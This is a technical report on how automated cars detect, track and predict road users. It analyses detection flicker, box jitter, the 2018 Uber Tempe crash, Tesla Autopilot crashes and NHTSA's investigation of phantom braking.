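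Engineers can shorten the wait by not requiring the detections to be consecutive. If the detector has a 60% chance of finding the object in each frame, three detections take five frames on average, or 0.14 seconds. This produces more false tracks, because two stray detections followed a little later by a third now count as an object.

### When to give up on a track

A deletion rule can remove the track of an object that is still there. Suppose the software deletes a track after five misses in a row, or 0.14 seconds. If the detector misses a lorry in 10% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of five misses in any given five frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A visible lorry would then lose its track about once every 51 minutes.

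Misses are not independent, though, because whatever made the detector miss the lorry in one frame, such as glare, a partial obstruction or an awkward angle, is usually still there 28 milliseconds later. Suppose the detector still misses the lorry in 10% of frames overall, but each miss makes the next one 80% likely. The chance of missing it in a given five consecutive frames is then 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%, and a run of five or more misses would begin about every three and a half seconds. Two detectors with the same miss rate can therefore produce very different tracks, so an engineer can't tell from the miss rate alone how often the car will lose an object.

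In an extreme case, the flashing emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues filmed made detection scores rise and fall about 1.3 times a second. If a score stayed below the threshold for half of each cycle, the gap would last about 14 frames at a Tesla's frame rate, far beyond a five-frame limit. That may be part of why standard trackers did not make up for the lost detections.

Correlation also weakens the confirmation rule. If a shadow produces a false detection in 1% of frames, and each false detection has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 156. It would be 1 in a million if the errors were independent. Waiting a few frames removes random noise but does little against a reflection that looks like a car for a whole second.

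Deleting a real object's track also causes a delay that outlasts the gap in detection. When the detector finds the lorry again, the software has to start a tentative track, wait for confirmation and re-estimate the lorry's speed.

Longer coasting prevents this, but the predictions get worse with time. Suppose the car ahead starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just as the detector loses it, and the tracker assumes that its speed is constant. The predicted position is wrong by only 8 centimetres after five frames, but by 64 centimetres after 0.4 seconds and 4 metres after a full second, when the predicted speed is also wrong by 8 metres per second. Coasting can also keep tracking an object that has left, and the automated car may brake for it. Coasting therefore suits gaps of a few frames, while objects hidden for several seconds need other methods.

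Taherin and colleagues use a cautious rule to keep objects through detector flicker. When no detection matches an object, their software outputs a predicted box, which they call a rescue, only if the object's last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5 and the software has not already rescued it twice in a row. A rescue does not count as a measurement, so the filter's uncertainty keeps growing. A real match resets the rescue count, and without one the software removes the object after two rescues.

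In early trials, allowing five or eight rescues in a row reduced accuracy because old boxes stayed in places the objects had left, so the researchers set a lower limit. Their clips ran at five frames a second, so two rescues covered 0.4 seconds and eight covered 1.6 seconds. At 36 frames a second, two would cover only 56 milliseconds. Taherin and colleagues therefore advise setting the limit as a short period of time rather than a fixed number of frames.

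How much rescues help depends on what they are compared with. The 4-point gain in accuracy from rescues was measured against a version that deleted a confirmed object after a single miss, which is harsher than most trackers. Compared with running the detector on every frame without tracking, the full system skipped the detector on about a fifth of frames to save energy, and its accuracy rose 0.8 points with one detector and fell 0.5 to 1.2 points with the other two. On a stricter score that requires tightly fitting boxes, it lost 3.7 to 4.8 points with all three. Predicted boxes are good enough to show that an object is there, but they mark its edges less exactly.

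### How jumping boxes create false speeds

A detector can find an object in every frame and still cause tracking errors, because its boxes jitter, meaning their position and size change slightly between frames even when the object is still. If a parked car's box jumps 20 centimetres between two frames taken 1/36 of a second apart, the car appears to move at 7.2 metres per second, or 16 mph. The Kalman filter averages out much of this jitter, but only if the jumps are small and change direction often. When a box drifts one way for several frames, the filter treats the drift as motion.

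A false speed can do more harm than a slightly misplaced box because it can make a car parked beside the lane appear to be pulling out into the automated vehicle's path. The software that forecasts other road users' paths seldom corrects the error, because it typically treats boxes and past tracks as exact, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

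In *Taming Perception Jitter*, Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026) studied this problem with a research car at the Technical University of Munich. The car detects objects with lidar and runs Autoware, an open-source driving system. On the road, it kept slowing or stopping for parked cars. In one scene, diagonally parked cars hid parts of one another, and the boxes around them shifted as the research car approached and different parts were hidden. The software estimated that two of the parked cars were moving at 2.2 and 3.3 metres per second on paths that crossed the research car's. In another scene, it predicted that a car parked at the kerb would merge into the lane at 5.0 metres per second.

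Autoware's standard remedy is to treat any vehicle below a set speed as stationary, which fails when the false speed is as high as a real one. Schröder and colleagues instead asked whether the apparent movement was larger than the uncertainty of the boxes could explain. They retrained the detector to report a variance for each object's position along with the position itself. Their software then collects up to ten recent detections of an object, splits them into an earlier and a later half, and compares the average positions:

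z = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions in the two halves, s₁² and s₂² are the average variances the detector reports, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of detections. If z is above a threshold, the software classifies the object as moving. Otherwise it sets the speed to zero and replaces the position with the average over all detections. With a threshold of 1.96, the software would in theory misclassify 5% of stationary objects as moving.

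The independence problem arises here too. Suppose a parked car's average position shifts by 0.3 metres between two halves of five detections each, and the detector reports a typical error of 0.2 metres. Treating the detections as independent gives a z of 2.4, so the parked car counts as moving. But if one box is too far left, the next probably is too, so five detections hold much less information than five independent ones would. Schröder and colleagues therefore set n₁ and n₂ to 1, which in this example reduces z to 1.1, and the car counts as stationary. They still had to tune the threshold by hand.

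The team tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving recordings, and found no advantage over the simple speed rule. Average precision for vehicles was 0.94 with the new method and 0.95 with the speed rule, and for pedestrians it was 0.98 with both. On the road, however, the team reports far fewer false predictions of movement and fewer unnecessary stops.

They attribute the difference to the data. In nuScenes, almost every vehicle was either clearly still or clearly moving, so any sensible rule could separate the two groups. Their own recordings contained many objects that appeared to move, but whose movement was small compared with its uncertainty. A speed rule treats these objects as moving, while the new test rejects most of them.

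This explanation is plausible, but the road results are weak evidence of how much the method helps. The test drives had no labels showing which objects were moving, and the paper does not report how many stops were avoided. The retrained detector also underestimated its sideways errors, which makes jitter look more like real motion.

*Vision-Language-Motion Maps* (2026) supports the general idea in a different setting, indoor recordings from depth cameras. It compared raw apparent movement with movement divided by its uncertainty. Dividing by uncertainty reduced the rate of false reports of movement among distant stationary objects in all six recordings, from 98.5% to 13.4% in the best case and from 67.2% to 64.9% in the worst. In simulation, the two methods performed equally well with perfect depth measurements, but dividing by uncertainty did clearly better with realistic noise. The Munich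 results also showed little difference on clean data and a larger one on noisy data. Camera-only cars, which have to infer distance from images, might gain even more, but neither study tested one.

The test also creates a safety risk, because if it classifies a slowly moving car as stationary, the planner will not allow for the car entering the lane. The Munich team saw no such case on its drives and notes that the software would still update the object's position. A longer window makes the classification more reliable, but the software then takes longer to register that a parked car has begun to pull out. The software first classifies an object after only two detections, when it is most likely to be wrong.

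Developers can also reduce jitter in the detector itself. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) trained a detector to give consistent results for the same object at different moments. The detector's score for vehicles rose by 5.48 points to 86.00 on the paper's own stability scale. A steadier detector gives the tracker more consistent input and adds no delay while the car is driving.

### Tesla's patent application

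In May 2023, Tesla filed a patent application, "Vision-based system with thresholding for object detection", for a confirmation rule in cars that rely on cameras. The Daily Upside's *Tesla Strengthens AI Vision Models for Self-Driving* says the rule is meant to keep the car from reacting to "phantom objects" caused by reflections, smoke, fog or lens flare. It reports that the software compares new detections with objects it has tracked over time to decide whether they are real.

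The claims define the threshold as a number of consecutive observations, not a confidence score, according to a patent-office document reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *VISION-BASED SYSTEM WITH THRESHOLDING FOR OBJECT DETECTION*. The software records the results from successive images and assigns or updates a property of a tracked object, such as its position, rotation, velocity, acceleration or class, only after that property has appeared enough times in a row. Some claims let the threshold depend on the level of confidence or on image quality.

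A separate count for each property could stabilise labels as well as detections. For example, if a new label had to appear in four successive frames before the tracker accepted it, a lorry mislabelled as a car for one frame would keep its correct label. At 36 frames a second, the same rule would delay a correct change of label by at least 0.11 seconds, and by more if the new label flickered. A count for velocity would filter out brief false speeds but slow the response to a car that had begun to brake.

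The US patent office had not granted the application by April 2026. Its examiner rejected it for the fifth time in March, saying that two earlier patent filings made the idea obvious. One of those filings required an object to keep a minimum size over a set number of consecutive scans.

Neither the application nor a granted patent would show that Tesla's cars use the rule, since companies often seek patents on methods they never put into products. The Daily Upside noted that Tesla was releasing an FSD update intended to stop phantom braking, but could not determine whether the update included the rule. Even if Tesla used the rule in 2023, it later moved to a single driving network, so the rule may have little influence on when the car brakes.

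## How changing labels erased a pedestrian's motion in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one Uber employee at the wheel to supervise. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it kept changing her label. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she was going.

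The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), report HAR-19/03, lists almost moment by moment how the system labeled the pedestrian and what path it predicted, which most crash files do not.

Besides cameras, the car had eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres. Radar detected Herzberg first, and every later label in the record came from lidar. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so darkness and poor distance estimates explain little of what went wrong.

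### The labels and the predicted paths

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when the label lasted |
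| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left towards its lane, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the road like traffic. Her position at the first detection and the lane widths in the report imply that she covered about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, an average of 1.6 metres per second.

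The prediction made 1.5 seconds before impact was especially harmful. Herzberg had begun to enter the car's lane, but the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, that plan was impossible.

### Why a new label erased her history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The software inferred the goal from the object's label and location. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the software had already detected the object. When the label changed, the software ignored this history in its new prediction.

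The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it had no typical behaviour to assume for something it could not identify. Without a goal or a history, it used only the object's present position and treated the object as stationary. It also disregarded the object as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Assuming that an object is stationary is reasonable for a bin or a traffic cone, but an unidentified object could be moving.

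By 2.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg had been in view for three seconds and had walked about 5 metres across the road. A tracker that kept those positions and assumed a constant speed would have predicted that she would enter the car's lane. But the label had just changed to "bicycle", so the software predicted that she would not move.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

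It is hard to tell whether the lost history or the missing goal contributed more to the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, and it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. But those histories covered only about 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, in which she would have moved half a metre at most. The record cannot show whether three seconds of sideways movement would have outweighed the software's assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

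### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. The stopping distance below is this report's calculation from these limits, not an NTSB figure, and assumes a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph).

Distance while the braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.7 metres

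Speed at the end of the build-up: 20 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 = 15.1 metres per second

Distance from there to a stop: 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres

The total stopping distance is 42 metres. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so it could have stopped with about 8 metres to spare if it had started braking then. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected an emergency, the car was about 22 metres away, which was about 20 metres too close for a full stop within the limits.

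But braking at 2.6 seconds would have required predicting that Herzberg was about to walk into the car's lane. She was still in the next lane, and a car cannot brake hard for everything beside its path. The best evidence for that prediction was the history of her movement, which the software had just discarded.

### How much the other causes mattered

The software did not brake hard 1.2 seconds before impact either. Avoiding the collision required more braking than the limits allowed, which triggered what Uber called action suppression. The software held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

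Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Trackers wait for several detections for much the same reason, but Uber's pause came at the end of the process, when the car needed to act immediately.

If the hazard remained after the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

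Removing only the pause would have helped modestly. By the author's estimate, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to between 31 and 35 mph, because the braking built up slowly. If it had built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had it switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

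Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the NTSB describes the pedestrian function as working only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that moment. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track, using the same model of car and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so prompt, hard braking at that point could still have made a great difference.

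The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last safeguard, but phone records show that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

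The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety management. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators, and it had no safety division. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber said it had safety policies and procedures but no formal safety plan.

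Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company had reason to expect them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they encountered such pedestrians, and it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

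The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the relabelling. The NTSB did find that the software failed to classify Herzberg and predict her path, but it treated this as a limitation that Uber should have expected in a system under development and guarded against. That is a fair way to assign responsibility, since an attentive operator or working emergency braking could probably have saved her despite the changing labels. The labels matter more for explaining why the car still needed a last-moment intervention after detecting her from about 107 metres away.

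### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

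Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company said this version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she would cross the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

This result is weak evidence for the history fix in particular. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that the September version contained other changes. If that version identified Herzberg correctly from 4.5 seconds before impact, it may hardly have needed to carry her history from one label to another. The evidence is also weaker because the claim came from Uber itself.

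There was little road evidence on the effect of removing the pause. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The company reported no increase in false alarms after the change, but at that speed a car needs far less distance to stop and can wait longer before braking. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

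In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the case as ongoing in April, with no findings about the cause of the crash.

### Separating an object's history from its label

Developers still have good reasons to use labels in tracking. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gave a Kalman filter different uncertainty settings for each class of object. On the nuScenes driving recordings, this substantially reduced how often the tracker confused one object with another.

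A tracker that joins detections only if they have the same label can lose an object when its label changes. *QDTrack* (2022) describes a case much like Tempe, in which such a tracker loses a cyclist when something hides the bicycle and the label changes from "rider" to "pedestrian". *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) instead matches objects regardless of label, then gives each track the label it has received most often. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) also ignores class when matching objects, and argues that developers should score classification and tracking separately.

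A majority vote would have steadied Herzberg's label but not corrected it, because "pedestrian" was never among the candidates. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed would have helped more. Another option is to give the prediction software the probability of every class. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, prediction software typically uses only the most likely class, and one method that used all the probabilities made better predictions when the label was uncertain. If an object was 50% likely to be a vehicle and 45% likely to be something unknown, the forecast would then change gradually as those probabilities shifted.

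Lidar labels can also depend on the angle of view. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that gave 47 of 48 tracked objects the right label for most of their time in view. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. Labels also changed while the system was still estimating an object's size, and the paper suggests using the track's past labels to make the current one more stable.

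A car can lose an object's history without any change of label. *ADPerf* (2025) tested a driving system that treated an obstacle as gone after more than a second without a detection. When the obstacle reappeared, the system had no record of its past positions, so it predicted the obstacle's path badly, kept replanning and froze the car. In a simulation described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the Apollo driving system detected a pedestrian, missed the person for only a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.

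*HiMAP* (2026) proposes bypassing the tracker and reconstructing each object's past path directly from detections without object IDs. This would protect the forecast from a broken track, but the detector must still have found the object often enough to reconstruct its path.

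## Missed vehicles and braking for nothing in Tesla Autopilot

Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg early but misjudged where she was going. Teslas using Autopilot have made simpler errors. Some have driven into lorries and a fire engine without braking, and many more have braked on a clear road, which drivers call phantom braking. Both errors depend on how much evidence the software needs before it brakes. Requiring less evidence would reduce the number of missed lorries but increase braking for shadows.

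### Why false alarms outnumber real hazards

Real hazards are rare, so even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose a car's software decides a million times whether to brake hard, and a real hazard is present in 100 of those cases. The table uses invented figures to compare two settings of the same detector.

| | Brakes on weak evidence | Brakes only on strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
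| Hazard, car brakes | 99 | 90 |
| Hazard, car does not brake | 1 | 10 |
| Clear road, car brakes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clear road, car does not brake | 998,900 | 999,890 |

With the first setting, the software is right 99.9% of the time, but the road is clear about ten of every eleven times the car brakes. The second setting produces a hundredth as many false alarms but misses ten times as many hazards. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better detector could reduce both.

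Where to set the threshold depends on the harm that each error does. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real hazard, and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake once the probability of a hazard passes 0.1%. But if an attentive driver would catch 95% of the misses, a miss is only 50 times as harmful on average, and the threshold rises to about 2%. It is therefore reasonable for a driver-assistance system to wait for more evidence than a driverless car, but only if the driver is watching. The threshold can also differ by response. Slowing gently needs less evidence than an emergency stop because it does less harm if the hazard isn't real.

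Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Carmakers have tended to guard against false alarms in these systems. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the agency's report on its first Autopilot investigation, notes that Tesla and a comparable carmaker designed their classification software to avoid braking for false detections. Tesla's AEB also required the camera and radar to agree before it braked.

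Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more hazards. Suppose each of two sensors detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of clear-road cases, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.01% of clear-road cases, but the car responds to only 90% of hazards. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it responds to 99.8% of hazards but brakes for nothing in 2% of clear-road cases.

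The harm from a perception error also depends on how long it lasts. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers added such errors to an automated car. Errors in recognising objects roughly quadrupled the odds of an accident, more than errors in position or timing did. How often the errors occurred and how long they lasted also made a significant difference.

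### Four Autopilot crashes

The NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot engaged between 2016 and 2019. The Tesla's driver died in three of them, and nobody reported an injury in the fourth, in Culver City.

| Place and date | Car | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 7 May 2016 | 2015 Model S | Side of a lorry crossing the road | 74 mph |
| Culver City, California, 22 January 2018 | 2014 Model S | Back of a parked fire engine | 31 mph |
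| Mountain View, California, 23 March 2018 | 2017 Model X | Crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier | 71 mph |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 1 March 2019 | 2018 Model 3 | Side of a lorry crossing the road | 69 mph |

In Williston, a lorry turned left across the Tesla's path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car neither warned its driver nor braked, although its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

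NHTSA explained that the camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, whose software recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of images of vehicle rear ends. It did not treat the side of a trailer as a valid target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla, but this lorry was crossing. AEB needed both sensors to agree, so either limit was enough to prevent braking. The NTSB based its conclusion on these design limits rather than on the bright sky behind a white trailer, which Miller's account mentions.

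Other carmakers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA surveyed a dozen of these companies and found that, up to the 2016 model year, none had designed its AEB to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

An earlier NHTSA-sponsored research project had tested AEB on crossing traffic. The systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. The project's engineers thought the feature was unlikely to reach production soon, partly because braking for crossing vehicles might produce more false alarms. The trade-off between missed vehicles and false alarms had therefore shaped what these cars could do long before the Williston car hit the lorry. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

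The Williston records cannot show whether the detector flickered. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables, and investigators recovered some camera images, but the images came from an earlier, unrelated event. The camera software may have given the trailer a low score or never proposed it as an object.

The Culver City car detected the obstacle, but far too late. According to the car's data in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), it was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in a carpool lane. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved right to avoid a fire engine parked diagonally across the lane. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards the 80 mph that its driver had set. It detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 seconds before impact, but AEB never activated.

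Earlier detection would have let the car stop easily. If it accelerated steadily over the last three seconds, it was about 35 metres from the fire engine at the start of that period, and braking at 1.3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. One second before impact, it would have had to brake at 5.8 metres per second squared. At 0.49 seconds, it was less than 7 metres away and could no longer stop, although immediate braking at 10 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph.

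The NTSB calls this a "cut-out scenario", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one. Such cases are hard because the system has little time to detect the obstacle and judge the threat. Tesla also told investigators that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The record shows that the system detected the fire engine late, but not why. The engine's emergency lights were flashing, and Feldman and colleagues later found that such lights can disturb detection, but the NTSB had no camera data that could show whether this happened in Culver City.

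Mountain View is mainly a case of faulty steering. As the Model X approached a point where an exit lane split from the motorway, it moved left into the paved triangle between the lanes and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to "system limitations" and also blames the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game. He had used Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes, according to *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. The car failed to stop for a fixed object, but it had first failed to stay in its lane, so the crash is weaker evidence about missed vehicles than the other three crashes.

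The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. A lorry pulled out of a private driveway and began crossing the highway at about 11 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. This time Tesla described a perception failure. Its camera software "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or a danger, according to the NTSB's summary of Tesla's account, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). Tesla also told the NTSB that the car's collision warning and AEB were not meant to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

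Inconsistent detection and a design that excludes crossing traffic are different explanations that call for different remedies. The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the lorry at some moments and lost it at others, as happens when a detector's scores move above and below a threshold. Better tracking might have helped with that, but even a perfectly steady track might not have triggered an emergency stop if AEB ignored crossing vehicles. Allowing AEB to brake for crossing lorries would also have done little good if the software kept losing them.

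Tesla's wording is also consistent with the software having tracked the lorry for a while without treating it as a threat, which would be a failure of prediction or planning. Uber's crash record listed labels and predicted paths moment by moment, and a similar record for Delray Beach could show whether this happened. Without one, the crash is a strong hint that unstable detection contributed to a death, but it does not show how much it contributed.

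The two Florida crashes also show that a design limit can persist after a change of hardware. The Delray Beach car had a later system than the Williston car, with different sensors that Tesla began fitting in October 2016. Crossing traffic was still outside the limits of its emergency braking, and drivers could still turn on Autopilot on roads where lorries crossed. In both cases the NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Tesla's design contributing. In Delray Beach it specifically criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

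Other makers' cars have missed stationary vehicles too. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In later crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA found that the software "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". This wording again combines two different failures.

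### Phantom braking and investigation PE22002

In November 2021, complaints to NHTSA about Teslas slowing down for no reason began to rise. On 16 February 2022 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act and announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters (*U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

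NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, they total 25,900, or nearly four for every 100 cars. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, but does not explain which reports that number covers. If it covers all of them, the reports came from about 0.5% of the fleet, at an average of seven per car. The agency found no crashes, injuries or deaths.

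Drivers typically described their cars losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in their lane. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², which is gentle braking, while losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², close to the hardest a Tesla can brake. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely.

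The needless braking happened while drivers were using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. NHTSA treats it as separate from automatic emergency braking, which runs whether or not those systems are on and sounds a warning when it acts. A Tesla could therefore brake for nothing under cruise control and still fail to make an emergency stop for a crossing lorry. The two functions had different rules, and fixing one error would not necessarily cause the other.

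According to NHTSA, two software updates that Tesla released in February and March 2022 targeted the parts of the system that affected unexpected braking. Complaints later fell to very low levels, but the timing of the complaints makes the updates' effect hard to judge. The table uses NHTSA's figures and a total of 758 complaints from the agency's May 2022 letter to Tesla, which IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* cites. The second, third and fourth rows are calculated by subtraction, which is valid only if all the totals count the same kind of complaint.

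| Period | New complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 |
| 17 February to early May 2022 | 444 |
| Early May 2022 to the end of 2023 | 357 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025 | 19 |
| 2026, to closing | 3 |

The largest burst of complaints came in the eleven weeks after NHTSA opened the investigation, when Tesla had released or was releasing both updates. Owners may have been reporting earlier incidents after reading about the investigation, so the burst does not show that the updates failed. NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the case and related news stories. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect less phantom braking, less publicity, or owners who had grown used to the problem or given up reporting it. The rate of unexpected braking per million miles, before and after each update,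 would be much better evidence of whether the updates worked.

Even a real decline would not show that Tesla had improved the detector. Tesla could have reduced false alarms by requiring more evidence before braking, as in the second column of the first table, which would also make the car miss more real hazards. The closing document has no figures for missed or late braking over the same period, so it cannot show whether Tesla did this or improved recognition.

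The file also contains only weak evidence about causes. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, which fits the idea that the camera software mistook shadows for obstacles. NHTSA adds that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar could plausibly have contributed, because radar does not respond to shadows and could have overruled a false detection from the camera. But Tesla changed its software along with its sensors, and NHTSA publishes no comparison of similar cars with and without radar. It also does not separate the reports by cruise control, Autopilot and FSD.

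Drivers can be wrong about why an automated car brakes. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a car that reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, which its driver blamed for the stops. A tool that translated the planning network's internal activity into recognisable concepts showed a strong signal for "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speed. Similarly, a driver's complaint that a Tesla braked for a shadow is good evidence that the car braked, but weaker evidence that the shadow was the reason.

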